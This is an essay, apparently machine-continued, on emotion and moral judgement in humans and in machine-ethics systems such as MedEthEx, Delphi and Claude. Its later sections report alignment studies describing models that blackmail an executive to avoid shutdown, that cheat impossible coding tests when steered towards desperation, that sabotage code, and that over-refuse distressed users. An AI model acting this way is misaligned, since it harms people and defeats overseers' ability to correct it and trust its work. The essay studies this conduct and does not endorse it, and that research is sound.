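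Firth's ideal observer needs more than knowledge and impartiality. Someone could know all about everyone's pain, have no favourites and enjoy all of it equally. Firth could say that such a person isn't normal, but then the theory depends on most people being reasonably kind, and what is normal isn't always good. We could add that the observer is fair and compassionate, but then we would be using our moral judgement to choose him, and couldn't use his reactions to explain right and wrong. To avoid this circle, Firth described the observer in non-moral terms, but that makes it hard to see why his reactions should have any authority over us.

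David Enoch raised a more general problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We check the time on a watch that works well because there is a correct time for it to show. Similarly, someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on our reactions can recommend informed and impartial reactions because they are more likely to be accurate. But if our reactions *create* the moral facts, corrected reactions can't be more accurate, because there are no independent facts for them to match. The correction then looks like a convenient way to avoid embarrassing results, such as that cruelty is fine wherever people enjoy it.

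Hume's account contains a reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, he thought that we correct our feelings because uncorrected ones keep bringing us into conflict, not to match a standard independent of them. The father and the conductor have to live in the same town, and they can't settle their dispute by appealing to how much the father loves his daughter. They need a verdict both can accept. It has to be impartial, because other people won't share the father's partiality, and informed, because agreement based on a mistake may collapse when someone discovers it.

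This explains why a sentimentalist would want to correct feelings, but it doesn't entirely escape the earlier dilemma. An agreement can end a conflict and still be unjust, as when a lower caste has come to accept a fifth of whatever there is to share. The sentimentalist can say that the agreement wouldn't last if the lower caste were well informed and unafraid. That may be true, but a rationalist will ask why the lower caste has to find the agreement acceptable when the upper caste could keep the peace by force. The natural answer, that the lower caste deserves a say, is a moral judgement.

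### What the critic still has to show

Sight can mislead us as systematically as sympathy does. Two lines of equal length look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point outward on one and inward on the other, even after we have measured them. Yet nobody concludes that sight only biases our beliefs about length. We correct the mistake with a ruler, which we read by looking at it. The father likewise corrected his anger partly by noticing what else he felt when he thought about the conductor and the other girl. So even if emotions often lead to mistaken verdicts, it doesn't follow that they only distort our judgement.

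To reach that conclusion, the critic must also assume that we can tell correct verdicts from mistaken ones without ever relying on feeling. Greene and Singer assume that muscular force doesn't matter and that people's deaths do. If reason alone can establish both claims, feeling may be dispensable. But if we accept either claim because of what we feel after careful reflection, their argument relies on some emotions to show that others are unreliable.

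The comparison with sight doesn't show that emotions are reliable. We have good independent evidence that our eyes are usually accurate, because people who trust them can catch a ball and avoid walking into walls. A person whose indignation is regularly misplaced gets no comparably clear sign of the error.

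## Building machines that make moral judgements

Anyone who builds a machine to make moral judgements also has to recognise its mistakes without a clear sign of error. A programmer can tell that a chess program has improved because it wins more games. Nothing comparable happens when a program advises a doctor to respect a patient's refusal of treatment, so its makers need some other standard of correctness. They have written in principles, collected other people's verdicts and, most recently, trained language models on reasons for behaving well. (A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, and that companies then usually train further to act as an assistant.)

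### Duties as numbers

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started by programming Bentham's utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their program, JEREMY. The user rates how pleasant an action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and enters how likely that is. JEREMY multiplies each rating by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the likelihood, and adds up the results. Suppose a frank remark is very likely to annoy Ann a little and somewhat likely to please Bob a great deal. The total is −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so JEREMY recommends the remark over silence, which scores 0. The program is impartial and never gets the sum wrong, but it relies on the user to judge intensities, which Bentham had no way to measure. The team moved on because of a different problem: such sums can favour killing one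 person to save five.

The Andersons turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty was stronger, but the Andersons wanted a program to learn this from cases on which ethicists agree. Their program, MedEthEx, deals only with whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets separate scores between −2 and 2 for preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. The program learned from four cases.

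| What the patient refuses, and why | Ethicists' verdict | Lead of that option on harm, benefit and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
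| Simple surgery on a facial growth that has made him an outcast, because he is resigned to his lot | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The program then looked for conditions that fit these verdicts and rule out the opposite ones. It concluded that one option is better than the other if its lead meets any of the following conditions:

- at least 3 on autonomy
- at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy
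- at least 1 on harm and −2 on autonomy
- at least 3 on benefit and −2 on autonomy

Now suppose a patient refuses the life-saving antibiotic because of a false rumour. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +1, with the last score only +1 because his decision isn't fully autonomous. Trying again leads by 4 on each of the first two scores and trails by 2 on autonomy, which is enough for the program to recommend it. The religious patient's decision is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 on autonomy. Trying again then trails by 3 on autonomy, which none of the conditions allows. The rule is to question a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and the patient would either suffer some harm or miss a large benefit. Under this rule, the program recommends accepting the refusal in 11 of the 18 possible cases and trying again in the other 7.

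Getting a rule for 18 cases from four examples is impressive, and anyone can inspect the rule. But most of the moral thinking happens before the program runs. If the religious patient belongs to a sect that would disown him for taking the drug, somebody has to decide whether his refusal is fully autonomous, and so choose between a 2 and a 1. That choice determines whether anyone tries again to save his life.

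Human feeling can enter through the ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and colleagues wanted their theory to agree with expert intuition, and the experts may have decided partly out of pity that the man with the growth should have a second conversation. They may instead have reached that answer by reasoning. The program stores only the answer, so it works the same either way.

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that the words in moral principles cause problems however programmers handle them. If programmers define "harm" strictly, the machine will act mechanically, like the robot in the film *I, Robot* that rescues a detective instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. If they let the machine interpret the word, it may find a loophole. If the machine learns the meaning from how people behave, it will probably pick up their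 vices.

### A Kantian machine

Thomas Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could classify an action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory without using scores, by testing its maxim for consistency. He recognised that the test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, which would make it empty, as Hegel had said Kant's was. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, therefore considered richer versions, such as one that uses rules with exceptions, as people do in common-sense reasoning. But he didn't build one, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) notes that he gave no detailed formal version either. In the 2011 reprint of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, he remarked that a machine might achieve only an imitation of ethical deliberation, and that a great many people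 may do no better.

Other researchers have since worked out the details. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) puts Kant's test into a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) sets out a logic that follows Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant. In one proof, a version of Kant's lying promise, Karli plans to get travel money from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The proof assumes that someone else wants travel money too, that a promise gets the money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. From these assumptions it derives the contradiction Korsgaard described between Karli's plan and a world in which everyone who wants travel money does the same.

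None of the assumptions refers to right and wrong or to anyone's feelings. But one of them is false, because people keep lending money even though some borrowers lie. Olson hopes to fix this by adding words like "most" and "few" to the logic. A more serious problem is that, even with this change, the same reasoning would forbid swimming early to have the pool to oneself.

Like Kant's own test, the logic depends on how someone describes the act. Olson proves that Karli may not murder a rival for a job, but admits that the murder might count as permissible if someone described it only by saying that she "destroys a collection of cells".

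The hard part is knowing which facts and descriptions matter morally, and better deduction wouldn't help with that. AI systems proved major open conjectures in mathematics in 2026, and the proof about Karli is trivial by comparison.

### Other people's verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI released the language model Delphi on 14 October 2021, with a paper and a public website. Users typed in an action, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that the model learned from 1.7 million examples of judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online.

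Many of the situations came from advice columns and forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. Delphi received only text, but human feeling probably shaped that text twice, first through the guilt or anger that made people write, and then through the crowdworkers' reactions to what they read.

Delphi could follow changes in a situation surprisingly well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. In the first version of the paper, human raters accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model without this training. Results like these support the idea that a machine can learn to apply moral words that nobody has managed to define.

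Some of Delphi's mistakes were merely odd. Nautilus reported that it judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Worse, users found that it called a white man walking towards you at night okay, but a black man doing the same concerning. Delphi had probably turned some people's fear into a moral judgement. Adam Smith would have asked whether an impartial spectator could share that fear, but Delphi's training had no such step.

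The accuracy figure measures agreement with raters, so Delphi could score well by sharing their mistakes, like the formula fitted to a caste society's verdicts. Anderson and Anderson (2007) had warned in *Machine Ethics* that people don't become experts in ethics just by making ethical decisions every day. Their own method relies on experts, who can also share a prejudice.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi's makers confused describing people's morality with prescribing one. They called the system descriptive, but its website gave answers such as "it's wrong", which are judgements. The difference matters when people disagree, because a survey can report both sides but someone deciding what to do can't follow both. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that when researchers gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality, its answers were somewhat inconsistent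 but tended to match the principles typical of the groups its annotators came from.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes the more modest claim that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. It acknowledges Delphi's biases and limited awareness of other cultures, and explores combining learned verdicts with written principles. Delphi was fairly good at predicting American opinion, which is useful, but accurate predictions don't show whether those opinions are right.

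### Reasons for good conduct

Companies that make chatbots usually train them on human preferences as well as on text. People compare two replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, treat this approval as a source of emotional cues. They point out that a model learns which comforting phrases get high ratings but gets no feedback on whether the phrases comforted anyone.

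The AI company Anthropic also trains its model, Claude, on explanations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. The company had reason to think that earlier methods were not enough. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that, in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer up to 96 per cent of the time to avoid being shut down.

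*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training models not to do this. Showing a model many situations like the test, along with the right responses, improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Adding the reasons for the responses worked much better. *How Anthropic aligns its models to be more ethically responsible* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that misbehaviour fell from 22 to 3 per cent when the responses included ethical deliberation.

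Some of the most useful training material didn't resemble the test. In one set of conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave advice. Training on these conversations cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero, even though the user faced the dilemma. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that started out better also continued to behave better through further training that used rewards. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail on this test.

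A model that has learned reasons may have more to draw on in a new situation than one that has memorised answers, just as someone who knows why compulsion is an excuse can work out how to judge an act done under hypnosis. But the experiments don't show that the reasons a model writes down produce its behaviour. Longer answers might also help simply because they contain more to learn from.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure besides blackmail in leading models that act on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A perfect score on blackmail is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that a model won't assist fraud.

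| | Written principles | Learned verdicts | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MedEthEx | Delphi | Claude |
| Input | Duty scores, and ethicists' verdicts on four cases | Crowdworkers' verdicts on everyday situations | Text of all kinds, people's preferences, and explanations of good conduct |
| Processing | Finds a rule that fits the verdicts and applies it | Learns which verdicts go with which descriptions | Learns to predict text, then to favour certain replies and reasons |
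| Output | "Accept" or "try again" | A short verdict on any action | Advice, arguments and actions |
| Typical failure | Someone scores or describes the case badly | It repeats a common prejudice | It behaves well in one situation and badly in another |
| Where feeling can enter | The ethicists' intuitions | The stories and the crowdworkers' reactions | The writers of the text, the people who rate replies and the authors of the constitution |

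The Kantian machine leaves the least room for feeling because it doesn't rely on anyone's verdicts. But feeling may still influence the person who decides how to describe the act.

### Whether a machine that feels nothing can judge

A machine might give correct verdicts without understanding them, as a calculator gives correct sums. It might also understand something without being responsible for what it does. A four-year-old knows that hitting hurts, but we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. Critics of moral machines often object that the machines lack understanding or responsibility, so better verdicts alone wouldn't satisfy them.

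Carissa Véliz's *Moral Zombies* (2021) is about creatures that behave like moral people but have no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are much like this, and that they can be neither autonomous nor accountable. She argues that one has to have felt pain to understand what it is to inflict it. For something that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their weight. It can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

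Her description fits MedEthEx. The general argument is harder to assess. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand that it is wrong to burn someone. But they do feel fear, grief and disappointment, so they show only that moral understanding doesn't require one particular feeling. A creature with no experiences at all could know that people in pain scream and beg for it to stop, but it wouldn't know what pain is like, which is a large part of why pain is bad.

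So Véliz has a good case that something would be missing from the creature's understanding. Its verdicts could still be right, since it could learn from others what hurts and how much, as Vera learned to recognise unfairness. It might also be able to act for moral reasons, unless valuing requires feeling. A Kantian would say that a commitment of the will is enough for valuing, though it's unclear what would count as a will in a machine.

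Robert Sparrow's argument is about who makes a moral decision, and it would apply even to a machine whose verdicts were always right. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists with astounding accuracy. He does what it recommends and sleeps well.

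Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Brian is being sensible, while Adam seems shallow. If the mortgage app is wrong, Brian can tell himself that he acted on the best information he had. If Adam comes to believe that he made the wrong choice about his father, he will feel remorse, and remembering that the app was usually right won't help. Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in concluding that a moral problem belongs to a particular person, whereas anyone could do Brian's sum for him.

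Sparrow also holds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of whoever gives it. A woman who once had to decide whether to let her own father die can tell Adam that he will be able to live with either choice. An app could display the same sentence, but Adam would have no reason to find it comforting.

The example convincingly shows that Adam is shallow, but he would be just as shallow if he obeyed a panel of living ethicists without thinking. Sparrow accepts that people can reasonably ask for moral advice, and that anyone can explain a theory or offer a new way to look at a dilemma. If Adam has forgotten to ask what his father would have wanted, a reminder from a phone is as good as one from a friend. An adviser's life history matters more when she asks Adam to trust her than when she gives him an argument he can check himself.

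*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that a machine could have full moral standing without feeling anything. It starts from John Rawls's political conception of a person, on which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A sense of justice is roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and a conception of the good is the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. The paper argues that neither requires sentience, so a machine could in principle have both and make valid claims on the rest of us.

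They don't think any current system qualifies. They expect that someone would have to design a machine to have the two abilities, which must persist over a life. They also don't think such a machine should simply get the same rights as a human, because it would differ from us in what it needs to survive and why it cooperates.

This is a serious challenge to the view that only a creature with feelings can have a sense of justice, but it depends on which of Rawls's accounts one uses. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he connected the sense of justice closely with guilt, resentment and indignation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on his later *Political Liberalism*, which tries to avoid controversial claims about the mind. They expect that some of their arguments wouldn't work on the earlier account. Their argument also concerns standing, so a machine could be a full member of society, and answerable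 for breaking its rules, while understanding cruelty less well than its victims do.

Holding such a machine responsible would be strange in some ways, because it could admit a fault and pay compensation but couldn't feel guilty or suffer from a punishment. That may not matter for every purpose, since courts fine companies, which have no feelings apart from those of the people in them. At present, when a model misbehaves, its makers apologise if anyone has to, and they retrain it, which is a clear case of what Strawson called the objective attitude.

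### How people rate the advice

People often like moral advice from a machine when they don't know where it came from. In a 2024 study led by Eyal Aharoni, 299 Americans compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with ones that people had written. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked to guess which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's were better.

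*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

In four studies with 2,604 participants, published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted moral advice less when they knew it came from an AI than when they knew it came from a human. Even people who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. Participants also expected the AI to be utilitarian, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI.

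This suggests that many people share Sparrow's feeling that it matters who is speaking, though it doesn't show that they are right. The high ratings don't show that the advice was right either, because readers may reward a patient tone and clear prose. Appiah writes for readers who want to be entertained as well as advised, which may have lowered his ratings slightly.

### Whether anyone can measure moral competence

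Researchers usually use benchmarks to compare AI systems. A benchmark is a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can build one for ethics. Benchmarks contain errors even in easier subjects. In some widely used datasets, including a famous collection of labelled photographs, an average of 3.3 per cent of items are labelled wrongly. People can check whether a photograph shows a cat by looking at it again, but they can check a moral verdict only against other moral judgements.

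Test designers have often made the problem worse by using dilemmas like the trolley cases. Philosophers invented these cases to show where theories conflict, and they still disagree about the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni object that marking a model right or wrong on them assumes that there are objective moral facts. They prefer to talk about "values", because people then have to say whose values they mean.

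They are right about dilemmas, but their conclusion seems too strong for easy cases. We don't need a theory of moral facts to see that a model has failed if it tells a bored teenager to set fire to a cat. A set of such cases could identify terrible models, though it couldn't rank good ones.

Even widely shared answers can become outdated. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical AI is Not about AI* gives the example of respect for persons, which medicine didn't interpret as requiring informed consent until the 1970s. A benchmark from 1960 might have penalised a model for insisting on consent. The essay concludes that ethics "eludes computation" because no model can capture every interpretation a society might give to an ethical concept. No person can do that either, but we still think some people are good judges.

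Researchers have recently tried to test more than a model's final verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully prepared cases. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). A model that has seen thousands of discussions of the trolley problem may perform well by imitating them. To detect this, a tester can change a detail that should affect the answer, or one that shouldn't, and see whether it does.

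How a test presents the facts can also affect the result. Researchers compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard short cases, in which the writer had already picked out what mattered. When the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones, the result reversed. Newer models may be better at picking out the relevant facts. Adam's app wouldn't have had to do this, because he had already decided which facts about his father to type in.

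## Emotion-like states in language models and their effect on moral behaviour

Human emotion influences language models through the people who write their training text and rate their replies, and it may also give rise to emotion-like states inside the models. A model that learns to predict what people write has to learn how emotions affect people, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. Researchers at Anthropic looked for emotion-like states resulting from this learning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they change its behaviour.

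### Finding an emotion in a network

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises at each layer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched these activations for patterns associated with particular emotions.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
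2. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels each emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, so 1,200 per emotion.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, skipping the opening, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
4. For each emotion, they averaged the results across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
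5. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The remainder is the emotion vector. Suppose the activations were lists of only three numbers, averaging (4, 1, 2) over the "desperate" stories and (1, 1, 3) over all the emotions. Without the last step, the "desperate" vector is the difference, (3, 0, −1). Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its input text. If the activations are (2, 5, 2), adding half the vector makes them (3.5, 5, 1.5), and subtracting half makes them (0.5, 5, 2.5).

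The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said that a dose of Tylenol had taken all the pain away and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged.

Similar emotions also have similar vectors, and the main difference among the 171 is between pleasant and unpleasant ones. The vectors' positions on this scale correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models whose internal workings anyone can inspect, but they didn't test whether the vectors affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, since a simple analysis of the emotion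 words might reveal much the same one. The arrangement could just be knowledge about emotions, and the steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses it.

### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from formatting tables to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used a chess rating system to score each activity, based on which others Claude chose it over. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if Claude had previously picked an activity half the time, it would now pick it about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

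The best-known result comes from a test in which Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports how steering affected an early version of the model. (The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.)

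| Change to the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs |
| More "desperate" | Blackmail became more common |
| More "calm" | Blackmail became less common |
| Less "nervous" | Blackmail became more common |
| Moderately more "anger" | Blackmail became more common |
| Much more "anger" | It told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten him with |

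Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

This is good evidence that the vectors are among the causes of the model's conduct. If steering had merely disrupted the model, we wouldn't expect "desperate" and "calm" to have opposite effects. We can also fairly call the influence of desperation a bias, because adding the vector changes neither the model's situation in the emails nor the reasons against blackmail. However, the experiment measured what the model did, not whether it judged blackmail to be wrong. A desperate person may steal while believing that stealing is wrong, and desperation may similarly have affected Claude's conduct without affecting its moral judgement. The result for "nervous" suggests that some emotion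 vectors restrain the model, so removing emotion wouldn't necessarily make it behave better.

Desperation can also affect a model's behaviour without showing in its words. In another experiment, Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements, and it could pass the tests only by exploiting a flaw in them. Reducing "calm" led to more cheating and to outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning was sometimes methodical and showed no sign of emotion. A reader could easily mistake this for cool reasoning, just as Hume said people mistake their calm passions for reason.

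### Whether anger makes a model refuse

One of Anthropic's examples looks like moral indignation. A user asks for help increasing engagement among young, low-income people who tend to spend a lot. The "angry" vector is active throughout the reasoning in which the model identifies the request as harmful.

Anthropic's summary doesn't describe any test of whether anger leads Claude to refuse such requests. One test would be to weaken "angry" and see whether the model became more willing to help. Recognising the harm might produce both the anger and the refusal, and the model might refuse just as firmly without the anger. The closest evidence is that adding "hostile" made activities less attractive to Claude, but choosing between two activities isn't the same as refusing one. In the blackmail test, moderate anger made the model's conduct worse, so even if anger sometimes protects the vulnerable,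 it doesn't do so reliably.

Other researchers have connected the user's emotions with refusal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added statements of distress to harmless requests. The share that received no real answer rose from 5.7 to 22.9 per cent in the small model Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In their example, the model comforts the user and ignores the question. They then estimated how distress had shifted the model's activations in the directions that govern refusal, and reversed the shift. This reduced the figure for Qwen3-8B to 18.8 per cent, so the shift seems to account for part of the effect. They also cite a study by Sun and colleagues that links refusal to a pattern of activations for how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. These results show a bias against answering distressed users, which is unfortunate because people are often most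 upset when they most need an answer, but they don't show that Claude refuses out of anger.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Economists study something close to Strawson's indignation with the third-party punishment game, in which the person who can punish hasn't lost anything, unlike in the ultimatum game. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a version in which one player divides 30 points between himself and a second player, who has to accept. An observer with 10 points of her own then decides whether to wipe out everything the first player kept, at a loss to herself of 0 to 9 points. The second player gets no compensation, so an observer who cared only about points would never give up any to punish.

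Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 people with 4,068 "agents", which they created by giving each of four models the same 1,017 personal profiles taken from real participants. Because all the agents came from only four models, the study provides little evidence about how models in general behave.

People punished more often as the division became more unequal and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule. They rarely punished an equal split of 15–15, but punishment rose sharply at 16–14 and stayed high. They also responded less to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. A strict enforcer of this kind would give up 9 of its own 10 points to take 16 from someone who had kept one point more than his share, which Adam Smith's impartial spectator would probably consider excessive indignation.

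The models may have responded weakly to price because the points were worth nothing to them. Human participants could exchange their points for money, though each point was worth only 0.01 yuan.

After seeing each division, people and models also reported on a grid how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly. Among unfair divisions, more unpleasant feelings went with more punishment. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.19 in people, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 in o3-mini. To find out whether emotion caused the punishment, Liu and colleagues compared these results with those from a version that didn't ask about feelings. Both people and models punished more when they had to report an emotion first, and in three of the four models the increase was larger than in people. Reporting an emotion also made them punish slight unfairness more often and made them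 less sensitive to cost. People punished more after reporting a feeling than after doing a sum on a similar grid, so filling in the grid doesn't fully explain the increase in people.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models act on an intermediate emotional state, and that their experiment rules out a pattern copied from training text. The experiment doesn't rule this out. Once a model has written that it feels very bad about a division, that report becomes part of the text it continues from. In human writing, people who say they are outraged often go on to punish someone, so a model that had learned only this pattern would also punish more. The experiment does show that asking for an emotion changes the decision, but not that the model had an emotion to report before anyone asked.

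Newer models have superseded all four. The two of the four that reasoned before answering (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) were more sensitive to the price of punishing, so the all-or-nothing punishment may not be typical of current models.

### An emotion in the story

Emotion in the description of a case can also affect the verdict. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 situations from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones on which opinions differ. They made two new versions of each by adding an emotion. For example, a person who buys a pedigree puppy instead of adopting from a shelter does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

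Saim and Jiang also used groups of four claims about what people deserve, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your birthday, but not because his brother has died. They counted a reversal when, with the emotion added, a model rated the unreasonable claims in a group above the reasonable ones on average.

| Who judged | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
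|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

The stronger models changed their ratings much less. The four people, who each rated 100 situations, showed no systematic pattern. Negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. This is too little evidence to conclude that people in general are unaffected.

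The emotion in these stories belongs to the person who acted, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge's own emotion affects the verdict. A model could respond to the word "remorse" without feeling anything, as a magistrate can respond to a defendant's apology. Remorse made the models more lenient on average, although it is a negative emotion, while relief made them harsher, perhaps because it suggests that the person expected trouble. The models may even be right to respond to emotion, since someone who takes pride in cutting off a teenage daughter's internet access seems a slightly different parent from someone who does it sadly. The reversals are easier to call errors, because feeling joyful doesn't make it any more reasonable to expect a dinner because your boyfriend has been bereaved.

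### Thinking about fear and thinking fearfully

Researchers can induce an emotion-like state in a model by telling it to feel an emotion or by adding a vector for that emotion to its internal activations. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) compared the two methods, mainly in the small model Qwen3-4B. Without either, the model nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. For example, it would prefer a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars (worth 10 dollars on average) to a certain 5 dollars. When told to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. With a "fear" vector, it became more cautious but still took more risks when the potential gain was larger, as frightened people do.

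The model's written reasoning also differed between the two methods. After a prompt, it reasoned calmly about fear and concluded that a frightened person would avoid the gamble, whereas with the vector, the reasoning itself sounded frightened. Both methods made the model slightly less consistent with the four axioms of rational preference that Harsanyi used.

The moral results mostly followed the patterns that psychologists have reported in people:

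- Disgust led to harsher condemnation with both methods.
- Anger led to severer punishments in legal cases.
- Sadness and disgust led the model to refuse more unfair offers in the ultimatum game.
- Sadness led it to give more away when it could divide money as it liked.

Welfare payments were an exception. Studies have found that angry people allocate less to claimants, but the "anger" vector made the model allocate more. Tak and colleagues suggest the vector may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage.

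The result for disgust is the most puzzling, because later experiments have found almost no effect of incidental disgust on people's verdicts. The model's behaviour therefore matches the findings of the early studies more closely than it matches how people behave. It has presumably learned from stories, and perhaps from psychology papers, that disgusted people condemn more, and behaves accordingly. If so, we should be careful about using language models to learn whether emotion causes moral judgement in humans, since their responses may just reflect our theories about it.

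Disgust raised the model's ratings, but the model still condemned more harmful acts more strongly. Disgust therefore looks like a bias added to an existing judgement. A sentimentalist such as Prinz could reply that if condemnation consists partly of emotion, adding emotion should increase condemnation. Both accounts predict higher ratings, so the experiment can't show which is correct.

### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

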